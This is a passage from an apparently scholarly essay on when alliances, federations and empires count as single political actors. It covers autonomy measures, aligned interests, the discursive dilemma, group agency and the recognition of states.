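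Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, avoid part of this problem by looking for the transition in groups of cultural traditions, such as the techniques that together make up big-game hunting, rather than in groups of people. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like organisms. His argument seems stronger, and a group of hunting techniques would not be a political actor in any case.

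His main objection matters less for political actors than for biological individuals. A federation can sign treaties and fight wars without ever producing a second federation. The useful part of the evolutionary test is its question about breaking up the group, which political scientists can ask without assuming that states reproduce. But a test that required complete dependence would fail to identify the United States as an actor, because most American states could probably survive as small countries.

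### Lake's index of hierarchy

The political scientist David Lake measures how much autonomy one state has lost to another. International-relations scholars usually describe the world as anarchic because no government stands above the states. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, argues that many relationships between states are nevertheless hierarchical, because one state has authority over some of the other's affairs. This hierarchy comes in degrees. Student notes on his work at Wikisum, an archive of political-science summaries, list a scale from alliance through sphere of influence to protectorate.

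Lake's index covers American authority over other countries between 1950 and 2000. According to *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of an online course that uses his data, its security component combines American troops per head of the local population with a measure of the country's alliances. More troops and fewer independent alliances indicate more hierarchy. Wikisum explains independent alliances as those with states that are not also allied with the dominant state. A separate economic component covers monetary and trade dependence. A review on the publisher's page for Lake's later book on hierarchy mentions exchange-rate links and trade dependence among his measures.

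Lake's main finding is that states in hierarchical relationships spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than other states do. He interprets this as states giving up some sovereignty in exchange for protection. If he is right, the index measures more than the location of American bases, because it helps predict a decision that each government makes about its own budget.

A small ally may spend little on defense because it has accepted a large state's authority, or because it expects the large state to defend it anyway, which economists call free-riding. Spending figures alone can't distinguish the two. The difference should show when the large state gives an order that the small one dislikes, because a subordinate should usually comply, while a free-rider doesn't have to.

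The alliance indicator does not reliably distinguish states that are forbidden to act from states that choose not to. Switzerland has stayed out of alliances by choice, but on a simple count of independent alliances it scores zero, the same as a protectorate whose patron forbids them. The troop indicator helps here, because Switzerland hosts no American garrison, but it counts troops per inhabitant, which inflates the scores of small states. A thousand soldiers on an island of 300,000 people amount to 3.3 per thousand inhabitants, almost nine times the figure for 30,000 soldiers in a country of 80 million.

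It is also doubtful whether the relationships are as consensual as Lake's theory implies. Lake's *Regional hierarchy* (2009) treats authority as the outcome of an exchange between the dominant state and the subordinate state's citizens. Some scholars object to such contractual accounts because people can conform in public without accepting the hierarchy in private. Lake's later book *Indirect Rule* describes a dominant state that supports an allied group inside the client state, and the group adopts the dominant state's preferred policies in return. On this account, the client's government may comply willingly while much of its population would choose otherwise, so whether the member has lost its autonomy depends partly on whether "the member" means the government or the population.

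Lake has also changed how he describes the same relationships. According to Wikisum's notes, his 1996 article *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* contrasted the Soviet Union's hierarchical informal empire after the Second World War with the anarchic alliance that the United States chose. His later index gives America's allies positive scores for hierarchy over much of the same period. Both descriptions can fit on a continuous scale if Western Europe scores low and Eastern Europe would score high. But the index has no threshold at which a set of allies becomes a single actor. It measures each country's subordination to the United States, so two countries could both score highly while having few ties to each other.

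### Measuring autonomy in bits

Information theory offers a measure of autonomy that doesn't depend on armies or treaties, which makes it attractive for studying simulated actors. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008) found few quantitative measures of autonomy and tentatively proposed their own in *Autonomy*.

Suppose a member of a group chooses each year between attacking and staying at home, and does each half the time. Before the choice, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The general formula is

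*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible act. Now suppose the leader also does each half the time, and the member matches the leader in 90 per cent of years. Once the observer knows what the leader did, the member has a 0.9 chance of doing the same and a 0.1 chance of doing the opposite. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The leader's act has therefore removed about 0.53 bits, slightly more than half of the uncertainty. This does not necessarily mean that the member has lost about half its autonomy to the leader.

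Two independent actors can produce the same figure. Suppose raiders threaten the region in half of all years, and two villages that never communicate each respond appropriately 94.7 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. Their actions match when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90. Knowing what one village did again leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, although neither influences its neighbour. Their actions match because both respond to the same raiders, just as people in a crowd run together because they are all fleeing the same fire.

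An observer who has a record of the raids can remedy this by comparing only years with the same level of threat. Among years with raiders, one village's choice then gives no further information about the other's. But the remedy fails if a real leader always responds correctly to the threat, because the leader's act and the threat then coincide every year, and no amount of historical data can show which of them the member is following.

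An intervention can distinguish a member that follows the leader from one that decides independently. If the leader chooses by tossing a coin, regardless of the threat, a follower will still match the leader's choice 90 per cent of the time. An independent member will match it only half the time, so knowing the leader's choice leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the member's. A researcher can run this test in a simulation by overwriting the leader's decision.

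Historians have to rely on accidental interventions. In January 1762, during the Seven Years' War, the Russian empress Elizabeth died, and her successor, who admired the Prussian king, soon made peace with Prussia. Her death had nothing to do with how dangerous Prussia was, so it was somewhat like a randomized experiment. Austria and France, which had been fighting on Russia's side, stayed in the war until 1763, so they weren't following Russia's lead. Sweden made peace with Prussia in the same month as Russia. That suggests Sweden's choice depended on Russia's, but it doesn't show that Russia controlled Sweden, since a weak country may leave a war because its strongest partner has left. Interventions can also miss an influence. If a member would attack on an order from either its leader or its neighbour, cancelling one order makes no difference as long as the other arrives.

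The leftover uncertainty has another weakness as a measure of autonomy: it counts randomness as independence. A member that decides by tossing a coin gets the full 1 bit, though it can hardly be said to govern itself. Bertschinger and colleagues deal with this by asking how much the system's present state helps predict its next state, once the observer already knows the history of its environment. In symbols, this is the conditional mutual information

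*I*(*S*ₙ₊₁ ; *S*ₙ | history of *E*),

where *S* is the system and *E* its environment. To apply it here, take the member as the system and the leader as its environment, and suppose the leader attacks at random in half of all years. The two measures then give different results for four kinds of member.

| Member's behaviour | Uncertainty left once the leader's act is known | Information from the member's own past |
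|---|---|---|
| Matches the leader 90 per cent of the time | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Repeats its own last choice 90 per cent of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Always stays at home | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Only the member that repeats its own last choice gets a positive score from its own past. That makes sense for the coin-tosser and the follower, but less sense for the member that always stays at home, which might be a pacifist village that refuses every order to fight. That member scores zero because its choices have no variation to predict.

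The measure also assumes that influence runs in only one direction. In an earlier working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues explain that the measure works well when the system can't influence its environment, but that researchers should leave the environment out when the system fully controls it. Suppose a weak member decides for itself and a strong ally copies every choice at once. The ally's history then contains the member's present state, so the member's own past adds no information and its score is zero, even though it makes all the decisions. Milder cases can occur in the tribute model, where a weak actor can draw a strong one into its wars. Researchers therefore need to know who influences whom before they choose a formula, but the test was supposed to help them find out much of that.

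### Federations

The main objection to any test based on lost autonomy is that federations act as one while their members keep wide powers. American states have their own courts, police, taxes and criminal laws. Swiss cantons can make treaties with foreign countries on matters within their own powers. Yet the United States and Switzerland each go to war or stay neutral as a single country. If members had to lose most of their autonomy before a new actor could exist, two of the least controversial examples would fail the test.

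A natural approach is to measure autonomy issue by issue. Biologists do something similar. West and colleagues note that the ants in a *Formica exsecta* colony act as one unit when they forage or dispose of refuse, but the queen and workers clearly conflict over how many males and females to raise. The researchers would rather use such cases to study how conflict declines than argue over whether the species has completed a transition. Similarly, Lake holds that one state can have authority over only some of another's affairs.

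Averaging across issues would hide what makes a federation distinctive. Suppose its members always follow the centre on war and ignore it completely on schooling. An observer who knows the centre's choice then has 0 bits of uncertainty about a member's choice on war and 1 bit on schooling, for an average of 0.5. An alliance whose members match its leader 89 per cent of the time on both issues has the same average. But an enemy could count on facing the federation's whole army, while it could reasonably hope that one of the allies would stay out of the war.

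Measuring issue by issue makes the test easier to pass, perhaps too easy. Nearly every country follows common rules on international mail, so a researcher who looked only at mail could conclude that most of the world had merged into one actor. To prevent this, the researcher has to choose the relevant issues before looking at the results and explain the choice. War and treaties are reasonable choices for a would-be state, because those are the issues where outsiders most need to know whom they are dealing with. A company or a group of software agents would need a different list.

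Members' autonomy also depends on who can change the division of powers. Three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment to the American Constitution, so thirteen of the fifty can block one, but no single state can take back the power to make treaties. A member of the European Union, by contrast, can leave by giving notice. Two groups may therefore look equally united on foreign policy this year even though the members of one have given up much more autonomy than the members of the other.

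### Subjugation

Loss of autonomy also doesn't prove that members have become part of a new actor. Prisoners can't leave, aren't allowed to make most decisions for themselves, and do nearly everything according to a timetable and the guards' orders. They would score very low on all of these measures of autonomy, but nobody thinks that prisoners and guards have become one actor.

Lake's two security indicators have the same difficulty. Virginia hosts large American forces and has no alliances of its own, and the same was true of Japan under American occupation after 1945. But Virginians, unlike the Japanese, helped elect the government that commanded the troops. To detect this difference, an observer has to measure both the centre's influence on the members and the members' influence on the centre. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Self-Organisation* includes a related condition, "horizontality",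 under which no single agent can determine what a large number of others do. This would exclude a prison, but also an empire that a single core dominates, so it is too strict for anyone who wants to count empires as actors.

Removing the threat of force can show whether members were complying only because of it. For decades, most of the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe followed Moscow closely in foreign policy, and a record of their votes and alliances would have suggested very little autonomy. In 1989 it became clear that Soviet troops would no longer intervene to keep allied governments in power. Communist rule collapsed across most of the region within months, and the members dissolved their military alliance, the Warsaw Pact, in 1991. Poland and Hungary had kept their own armies, ministries and diplomats, and soon used them to apply to join NATO.

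## Must the members share interests, or the group have judgements of its own?

If the members of an actor must have interests in common, one could conclude from the Warsaw Pact's collapse that Eastern Europe never formed a higher-level actor with the Soviet Union. But that requirement might also exclude many countries that rulers put together by force, even though nobody hesitates to call those countries actors. Some philosophers look instead at whether the group can form coherent judgements when simply adding up its members' opinions would produce a contradiction. These two criteria classify empires, alliances and federations differently.

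### Aligned interests

Members' interests are aligned to the extent that what is good for one is good for the others. Biologists apply a strict version of this condition when they check whether a new organism has almost no internal conflict. A political observer could begin by checking whether all members gain when the group succeeds and lose when it fails.

Correlated payoffs don't always mean shared interests, though. Two villages in one valley have good harvests in the same years because they get the same rain, but they may still be rivals over the only well. Comparing payoffs across the choices open to the villages in a single year is more informative. If digging a canal would help one village and ruin the other, their interests conflict however closely their harvests match. In a simulation, the researcher can rerun the year with and without the canal and see who gains.

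Members who all gain from the group's success may still disagree about who should contribute to it. Suppose four allies can each contribute 10 units to a common defence, each unit contributed produces 2 units of benefit, and the allies share the benefit equally. If all contribute, the total benefit is 80, so each ally gets 20 and has a net gain of 10. If one contributes nothing, the total falls to 60 and each ally gets 15, which is a net gain of 15 for that ally and 5 for each of the others. All four prefer universal contribution to none, but each would prefer that only the others contributed.

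An observer should therefore check whether members contribute when nobody makes them. The best evidence comes when enforcement stops, as it did for the Soviet Union's allies in 1989. For example, a group might stop inspecting its members' accounts, which would let them free-ride. If they still contribute for years afterward, they probably have their own reasons to. A few months of contributions would not be enough, since members could be acting out of habit or fear that inspections will return. Axelrod's tribute model can't show this, because its allies join fights automatically.

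Between 1781 and 1789, the American states had a common interest in repaying the war debt, but they could free-ride because Congress could ask them for money but not compel them to pay. They often sent much less than Congress requested. The new constitution allowed the federal government to tax citizens directly. The states' interests probably changed little in 1789, but they could no longer withhold their citizens' share. If a group counted as an actor only when its members contributed willingly, the United States would have failed the test just as the case for calling it an actor became stronger.

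A defender of the test could reply that the states agreed to the enforcement. In the example of the four allies, each does better when all have to pay than when nobody does, so all four could rationally vote for a tax collector. This version of the test separates a federation, whose members chose to be bound, from an empire, whose provinces didn't. Even the American states' consent was not entirely free, since Rhode Island ratified the constitution only in 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

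Aligned interests aren't enough to make a group an actor, as wartime alliances show. From 1941, Britain and the Soviet Union each put enormous effort into defeating Germany, with no higher authority to compel them. They remained two actors, and were adversaries within a few years. Knowing members' interests helps more in predicting what a group will do if its enforcement fails than in deciding whether it is an actor now.

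### States built by extortion

The historical sociologist Tilly (1985) argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that the makers of European states were more like racketeers than like parties to a social contract. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. A government fits this definition to the extent that the dangers it protects its citizens from are imaginary or result from its own actions.

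In Tilly's idealised sequence, a lord takes money, soldiers and food from the people he controls to fight rivals outside his territory. To keep taking them, he has to defeat or buy off the local strongmen who want the same resources, and along the way he acquires tax collectors, courts and police. These make the next war easier to fund. Tilly stresses that the rulers were trying to beat their competitors and created national states without intending to.

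If this history is even roughly right, members' interests need not be aligned for a new actor to form. But the victims of extortion can also gain from it. Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince spends 50 million pounds on armed force, collects 75 million in taxes and keeps the other 25 million as tribute. One of his merchants pays 10 pounds of tax for safe access to foreign markets, while competitors abroad pay their own princes 15. The prince never asked for the merchant's consent, and the merchant can't refuse to pay. But his 5-pound advantage depends on the prince's army, so he has an interest in the prince's success.

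Rulers also created shared interests on purpose. Before the French Revolution, European governments relied on local magnates, who had considerable power in their own territories and might join a rebellion. Kings demolished castles and disbanded private armies, but they also gave magnates tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury, so that the magnates' welfare came to depend on the regime's survival. Ordinary people who resisted vigorously won guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Such a state might therefore fail a test for aligned interests in its first century and pass it in its third, even if it had fought its wars as a unit throughout.

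The reigns of child kings are a rough version of the free-riding test, because a regent was usually less able to punish disobedience. According to Tilly, regencies before the seventeenth century reliably produced civil wars. The historian Dietrich Gerhard, whom he quotes, adds that the last French regency, after the death of Louis XIV, was the only one that didn't lead to armed uprisings. By then the crown had destroyed the rebel lords' castles and drawn much of the nobility to court. The nobles may have kept the peace because they had come to want the monarchy to survive, or only because they no longer had anywhere to rebel from.

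Tilly warned that his essay contained few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". He also didn't expect coercion to produce shared interests everywhere. Many newer states got their armies from foreign patrons, so their rulers had less need to bargain with the population.

Tilly defines a national state as an organisation whose officials claim control over the main means of violence in a territory. Taxpayers can live under such an organisation without being part of it, which raises a further difficulty for the alignment test. An empire may pass the test easily if its members are only the officials, soldiers and cooperating magnates, since they all benefit from conquest, but it will probably fail if every conquered farmer is also a member. Tilly's history therefore does not settle whether the actor is the whole empire or only its core.

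### Majorities that contradict themselves

A group whose members want the same things may still be unable to decide what to do. Suppose three ministers agree that their country should mobilise if and only if the neighbour is preparing to attack (P) and their army could stop the attack (Q). They vote as follows.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | No |
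| Minister 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q", which is a contradiction. Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002) call it the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, and they proved that replacing majority voting with another rule of the same general kind doesn't remove it.

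Their theorem covers any group of at least two people who have to judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". It assumes that each person's judgements are complete (the person accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person also accepts whatever follows from the propositions accepted). No procedure can guarantee collective judgements with the same three properties while meeting all of these conditions:

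- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the individual judgements about that proposition, in the same way for every proposition.

The three ministers show why. Two of them support P, two support Q, and two support the negation of "P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, accepting P and Q commits it to "P and Q", whose negation it has also accepted. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it has rejected the negation. That commits it to P, which it has also rejected.

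### How groups escape the dilemma

Groups do make coherent decisions, so they must give up something. List and Pettit describe four workable ways to do so.

| What the group gives up | How it then decides | Whose views it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members' opinions converge until majority voting works | Those of the middle member, if members line up from left to right |
| Anonymity | One person decides | That person's |
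| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises, and the rest follows by logic | Possibly nobody's |
| Completeness | The group takes a position only with very broad support | Widely shared ones, with gaps elsewhere |

Only giving up systematicity can leave the group with a view that no member holds. List and Pettit give the example of three employees who own their company and are considering a pay cut to fund a safety device. They agree to accept the cut if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different claim, so all three oppose the pay cut. But each claim has a majority of two to one, so the company adopts the cut if the employees vote on the claims and accept what the results imply.

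In this sense, the group has views of its own. Its view still depends on its members, since anyone who knew the voting rule and all their opinions about the premises could work it out. But someone who inferred it from their opinions about the pay cut itself would get it wrong.

An emperor who decides everything can give an empire a perfectly coherent policy, but the policy is the emperor's rather than the empire's. An alliance that acts only when everyone agrees avoids contradictions by taking no position on disputed questions, though List and Pettit warn that such a group may be unable to get anything done. A large group can avoid contradictions without unanimity if it accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members agree, where *k* is the number of propositions to decide, counting each with its negation as one. The ministers have three propositions, so more than two-thirds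 must agree, which in a group of three means everyone. A federation comes closest to the premise-based method when its courts hold new laws to an existing constitution, even if most members would prefer an exception.

### Consistency as a test

A group may vote on the premises and the conclusion at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. To make the conflict explicit, suppose the budget surplus can pay for only one of the promises and the party has ruled out borrowing. One member wants both and accepts the cuts. Another wants only lower taxes and a third wants only more defence spending, so neither sees a need for cuts. Each promise then has majority support, but a majority also opposes the cuts needed to pay for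 both.

An observer can watch what the party does next. If it votes against the cuts and leaves both promises in place, it is only recording what the current majority thinks on each question. If it accepts the cuts or withdraws one of the promises, it is overruling a majority on one question to keep its positions consistent. If the party does this repeatedly, that is evidence that the group forms judgements as a unit. Because a consistent manifesto is easy to write, the observer should also check that the party acts on its decision in office.

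There may be few chances to use the test. If three people judge P and Q independently and are as likely to say yes as no, the ministers' contradiction arises in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent. Twenty such decisions would yield about two useful cases. The other eighteen would be little help, since a group whose majority judgements are already consistent will look consistent without any effort.

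A dictatorship can also pass the coherence test, so the observer also has to check whether more than one member's opinion affects the group's positions. In a simulation, a researcher can change one member's opinion at a time and see whether the group's position changes. If only one member's opinion ever affects it, the coherent judgement belongs to that member.

Official votes can also hide the dilemma. Suppose the ministers vote only on P and Q. Minister 2 believes P but thinks mobilising would be a disaster, so she votes against P. P now fails by two votes to one, and the country does not mobilise. In the official record, the group looks consistent and appears to have followed its majorities. An observer would need another source, such as the ministers' diaries, to discover that most of them believed P.

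### Do the members explain everything?

Minister 2's manoeuvre supports the view that groups have no judgements of their own, because what looked like the cabinet's opinion about the neighbour was one member's tactic.

The dispute predates the theorem. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises an exchange about corporations. Peter French argued that a company is an agent because its organisation chart and decision rules combine individuals' intentions and acts into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, who have minds, and that people who ascribe intentions to a company are only treating it as if it had a mind.

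Ludwig's *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017) applies a reductionist view to the discursive dilemma, in reply to Johannes Himmelreich's example of a court with three judges. The court must find against a defendant if majorities agree that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it and that due process was followed. Each judge doubts a different one of these claims, so none of them thinks the defendant guilty, yet the court finds him guilty. Himmelreich concluded that the court's actions are not reducible to those of the judges.

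Ludwig replies that "finds guilty" has two meanings here. It can mean that a judge personally thinks the evidence shows guilt, which none of the three does. It can also mean an official finding, which is a legal act that no judge can perform alone. The three perform it together by voting under a procedure they have accepted, and each intends beforehand that they will convict if the votes require it. To say that they convicted the defendant means, roughly, that each of them and nobody else directly contributed to a single event that was an official conviction. It doesn't follow that any judge convicted him alone, just as four people can carry a piano upstairs without any of them carrying it alone. Ludwig therefore sees no need for a fourth agent.

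Ludwig does seem to have shown that the dilemma alone can't prove that a further agent exists. But his argument concerns what sentences about groups mean, and it leaves room for higher-level actors of another kind. He discusses Ned Block's thought experiment, in which the citizens of China follow rules and pass signals so that together they perform the functions of a human mind and control a body. Ludwig says that if a mind consists in how its parts function, the resulting system is an individual agent, and it doesn't matter that its parts are agents too. We would then have to examine a real court or state to find out whether it is organised closely enough to qualify.

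Ludwig separately doubts that institutions qualify because, as Bratman explains in *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of Ludwig's book of that name, Ludwig thinks an agent needs a broad web of connected beliefs and aims, and a committee has only a few thoughts. List and Pettit accept the requirement but think some groups meet it, because dealing with discursive dilemmas forces them to connect their judgements. Bratman wonders whether groups have to meet it at all, since individual human agency may be only one kind of agency. He also points out that explaining how something works needn't eliminate it. Philosophers who analyse a person's action into beliefs, intentions and bodily movements don't usually conclude that the person did nothing, and one could likewise describe what the judges do as what happens when a court acts.

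I find Bratman's reply persuasive for anyone who wants a test rather than a theory of meaning.

Both sides expect the same verdict from the court, but they need different information to predict it. Ludwig's explanation requires knowing each judge's opinions, while a lawyer who treats the court as one body can often rely on its past rulings, even after every judge who made them has retired.

Bratman raises another problem about shared interests. Ludwig's account requires members of an institution to accept their roles in a way that includes intending the institution to function. Bratman borrows the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's example of a judge who works only for her pay. Under this account, she would not be a member of the state, although she hands down its rulings. Bratman suggests counting her as a member if other people, who do intend the institution to function, set up the incentives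 she responds to. The same amendment would cover the magnates whom Tilly's kings bought with offices and tax exemptions.

### Collective and corporate actors

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf has terms for groups that fall between a loose alliance and a single organisation. In *Games Real Actors Play* (1997), he distinguishes collective actors, which depend on their members' preferences, from corporate actors, whose leaders can act quite independently of the people they are supposed to benefit. A corporate actor's staff carry out its policy under employment contracts, whatever they privately prefer, so Shapiro's judge fits his scheme.

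Scharpf divides collective actors further according to whether members pool their resources and whether they pursue a common purpose.

| | Members control their own resources | The group controls pooled resources |
|---|---|---|
| Members pursue separate purposes | Alliance | Club |
| Members pursue a common purpose | Movement | Association |

Crowds and markets fall outside the table. Their members may produce a joint result, but they don't act in order to produce it.

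Real groups often combine several types. A military alliance that sets up a permanent headquarters with its own budget is partway to being a club, even if each government still decides when to send troops. The European Union resembles an association when national ministers vote in its Council, and a corporate actor when the Commission's staff enforce competition law against a member government's wishes. A federation usually has a corporate executive whose leaders answer to voters or member states. The core of an empire is a corporate actor, but the provinces are neither its staff nor its intended beneficiaries. In Scharpf's terms, they look more like resources that the core controls.

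An observer can often tell collective actors from corporate ones by watching what happens when members change their minds. A collective actor's policy should soon change too, while a corporate actor may continue as before. List and Pettit describe a different kind of independence, in which the group forms coherent judgements of its own. A company's managers may ignore its shareholders to keep the company's commitments consistent, or to benefit themselves. Only the first reason is evidence that the group is forming such judgements, so an observer has to look at why a group departs from its members' wishes as well as how often.

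### Are states persons?

The international-relations theorist Alexander Wendt goes further in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), where he argues that states are people too, in the sense that they really have intentions and interests. His conditions resemble French's. Individuals must share an idea of the state as an agent, and a decision structure must authorise some of them to act for it. A federation meets both. An ordinary alliance lacks such a structure, and an empire may have one without the shared idea, at least in its provinces.

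In a 2004 article, *The State as Person in International Theory*, Wendt considered whether states might also be organisms or have a collective consciousness. He was more tentative about these claims, and his argument that states have intentions doesn't depend on them. His main reason for that view is that scholars and diplomats predict a great deal by attributing aims to states, which he thinks would be hard to explain if the aims were fictional.

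Colin Wight objected that a state is a structure through which people act, and that calling it a person hides who did what. An older study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), suggests how much this can hide. The Soviet leadership wanted to install its missiles in secret, but the crews in Cuba laid out the sites in their standard pattern and at first left them without camouflage, which helped American analysts identify them. An observer who treated the Soviet state as a single person would have had to think of a reason why it wanted the missiles found. Allison instead explained the crews' behaviour by the routines of the organisations involved.

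Wendt's defenders can answer that people also bungle their plans, and nobody concludes that they had none. A government that keeps adopting incompatible aims and never reconciles them is more damaging to his view than one that carries out its plans badly. Patrick Jackson criticized the view on different grounds, arguing that personhood, for human beings as well as states, comes from how others speak of them and deal with them. If so, looking inside the state for a mind is the wrong way to find out whether it is a person.

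## Must outsiders recognise a new actor, and how are real cases judged?

If Jackson is right, an observer who wants to know whether a state is a person should look at how other states deal with it. International lawyers have long argued over a similar claim, that a country becomes a state when other states recognise it. Opponents hold that recognition only acknowledges a state that already exists. Many higher-level actors aren't states, but states are the best documented, because governments usually announce their decisions to recognise one another.

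Axelrod's third test is whether outsiders treat a group as one actor, which they can do without making announcements like these. For example, a government may negotiate every week with a neighbour while withholding formal diplomatic recognition.

### Does recognition make a state?

According to the constitutive theory, a country is a state only once other states recognise it. This makes statehood easy to check by looking up who has recognised whom. But Ryngaert and Sobrie (2011), in *Recognition of States*, point out that the theory leaves open how many recognitions are enough. If half the world's governments recognise a country, it is a state in its dealings with that half but not with the rest.

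The declaratory theory, said to be dominant among scholars and courts, makes statehood depend on facts about the country itself. Recognition confirms those facts and takes effect from the day they arose, so a hostile neighbour can't abolish a country by refusing to recognise it. But some bodies meet every condition and still don't enjoy a state's rights because nobody recognises them. Under the theory, it also doesn't matter how a body came to meet the conditions, so a successful invasion could produce a valid state.

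The usual list of facts comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), an agreement among American governments. A state should have:

- a permanent population
- a defined territory
- a government
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

Under Article 3, a state exists politically whether or not other states recognise it. Under Article 6, recognising a state merely means accepting it as a legal person with the rights and duties set by international law. Article 2 applies directly to higher-level actors, because it makes a federal state a single person in international law. Foreign governments therefore sign treaties with Brazil rather than with Bahia. But the convention has no rule for the difficult question of when a union of states has become a federal state.

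A company or a group of software agents has no territory, so it would fail this list however well it acted as a unit. The last two conditions, that someone can decide for the group and that the group can deal with others, apply to such groups more easily.

In *The State Between Fact and Law*, the lawyer Finck (2016) finds the fourth condition ambiguous. If "capacity" means practical ability, then Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, has some, since it has a foreign ministry and deals with Moldova and Russia. If it means legal capacity, only other states can supply it, by agreeing to deal with the newcomer under international law. On that reading, the declaratory theory's own list includes recognition. Finck also notes that the list omits independence, so a province with its own government might qualify. He concludes that recognition is constitutive, that it can make up for weak control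 over a territory but not for a lack of independence, and that control alone doesn't produce a state.

Ryngaert and Sobrie doubt that either theory fits what governments do. Some Arab states refused Israel diplomatic recognition but held it responsible for breaking international law, which makes little sense unless Israel was a legal person. Israel passes Axelrod's test on this evidence, because these states treated it as a single actor that could be blamed.

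### How governments have applied the criteria

When European empires broke up after the Second World War, governments often recognised former colonies that had little control over their territory. Finck says some had hardly any, and that it was enough for recognition that the colonial power had withdrawn and given up its claim. The Congo became independent on 30 June 1960. Its army mutinied within a week, and its richest province, Katanga, declared independence within two weeks. The United Nations still admitted the Congo that September.

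Rhodesia's white minority government, by contrast, declared independence from Britain in 1965 and controlled the territory effectively, but the Security Council told states not to recognise it and none did. States objected that it denied most inhabitants self-determination.

An older rule deals with conquest. After Japan set up Manchukuo in north-eastern China in 1932, the United States refused to recognise it. According to Ryngaert and Sobrie, that refusal grew into a general duty not to recognise states that owe their existence to a grave breach of international law. Under Article 11 of the Montevideo Convention, the parties also promise not to recognise territorial gains made by force. This complicates the use of Axelrod's tests today, since he considered empire the typical way political actors have grown. A modern empire might control its provinces and fight as a unit while international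 law required its neighbours to withhold recognition. Because their refusal would be a response to how the empire formed, it would be very little evidence about whether the empire was an actor.

Practice became less consistent when Yugoslavia broke up. In December 1991, the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, published new conditions for recognition, including democracy and respect for human and minority rights. Its members recognised Croatia in January 1992, although rebel Serbs held about a third of the country and the Community's own legal commission had found Croatia's protection of minorities incomplete. In April they recognised Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose government controlled less than a third of its territory. Macedonia met all the conditions, but Greece objected to its name and blocked recognition until 1993.

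Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. Two years later, the International Court of Justice advised that international law doesn't prohibit declarations of independence, but left open whether other states were right to recognise Kosovo. In *State recognition and dynamic sovereignty*, Kyris (2022) reports that about half the members of the United Nations recognised it, and that some had recently withdrawn recognition after lobbying by Serbia. The Montevideo Convention calls recognition irrevocable, but governments evidently don't feel bound by that.

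Diplomatic recognition in 1992 would have led an observer to overestimate how much territory Bosnia's government controlled and to underestimate how much Macedonia's did. Greece objected to recognising Macedonia because of the country's name and possible future claims to Greek territory, which had no bearing on whether Macedonia could govern itself.

### Turning statehood into coding rules

Researchers who study wars statistically need a dated list of states, so they have to decide hard cases. The Correlates of War Project, which collects data on wars since 1816, produced the oldest widely used list. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward published a revised list in 1999, and Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher later built a third, the International System(s) Dataset.

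| | Correlates of War | Gleditsch and Ward | International System(s) Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | More than 500,000, but members of the League of Nations or United Nations are exempt | At least 250,000, with smaller states listed separately | At least 10,000 |
| Control | Not in the formal rules, but the reason for several exceptions | A relatively autonomous administration of a territory | Control over much of the territory and over foreign relations |
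| Recognition | Before 1920, diplomatic missions with Britain and France; since then, membership of the League or United Nations, or missions from two major powers | Local actors and other states consider it independent | Other states recognise it |

The row on control is based partly on two Our World in Data pages. *Sovereign state* summarises Gleditsch and Ward's definition, and a matching page covers the third list. *gwstates*, the documentation for a copy of Gleditsch and Ward's data, gives their population threshold.

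The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) explains why it makes sense to count diplomatic missions when judging independence. Before the First World War, governments rarely used recognition as a political weapon. They mostly judged whether the newcomer could meet its international obligations, and most followed Britain and France. The project's founders chose missions over declarations because a government might recognise a country and then send nobody for decades, as European powers did with much of Latin America in the 1820s. After 1918, no two countries could serve as the guide in this way, so the project turned to the League of Nations, the United Nations and the major powers as a group.

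Outsiders have sometimes formally accepted more actors than there were. More than 25 states recognised Slovakia, including three major powers before the Second World War began, but the project left it off the list because it had signed its foreign policy over to Germany. The project also left off Manchukuo, which had missions from two major powers by 1937 but did not control its own foreign policy. India belonged to the League of Nations while Britain ran its foreign policy. Ukraine and Byelorussia had seats in the United Nations as a concession to the Soviet Union, which in effect gave one actor three votes. In each case, the researchers corrected the count with a version of Axelrod's first test.

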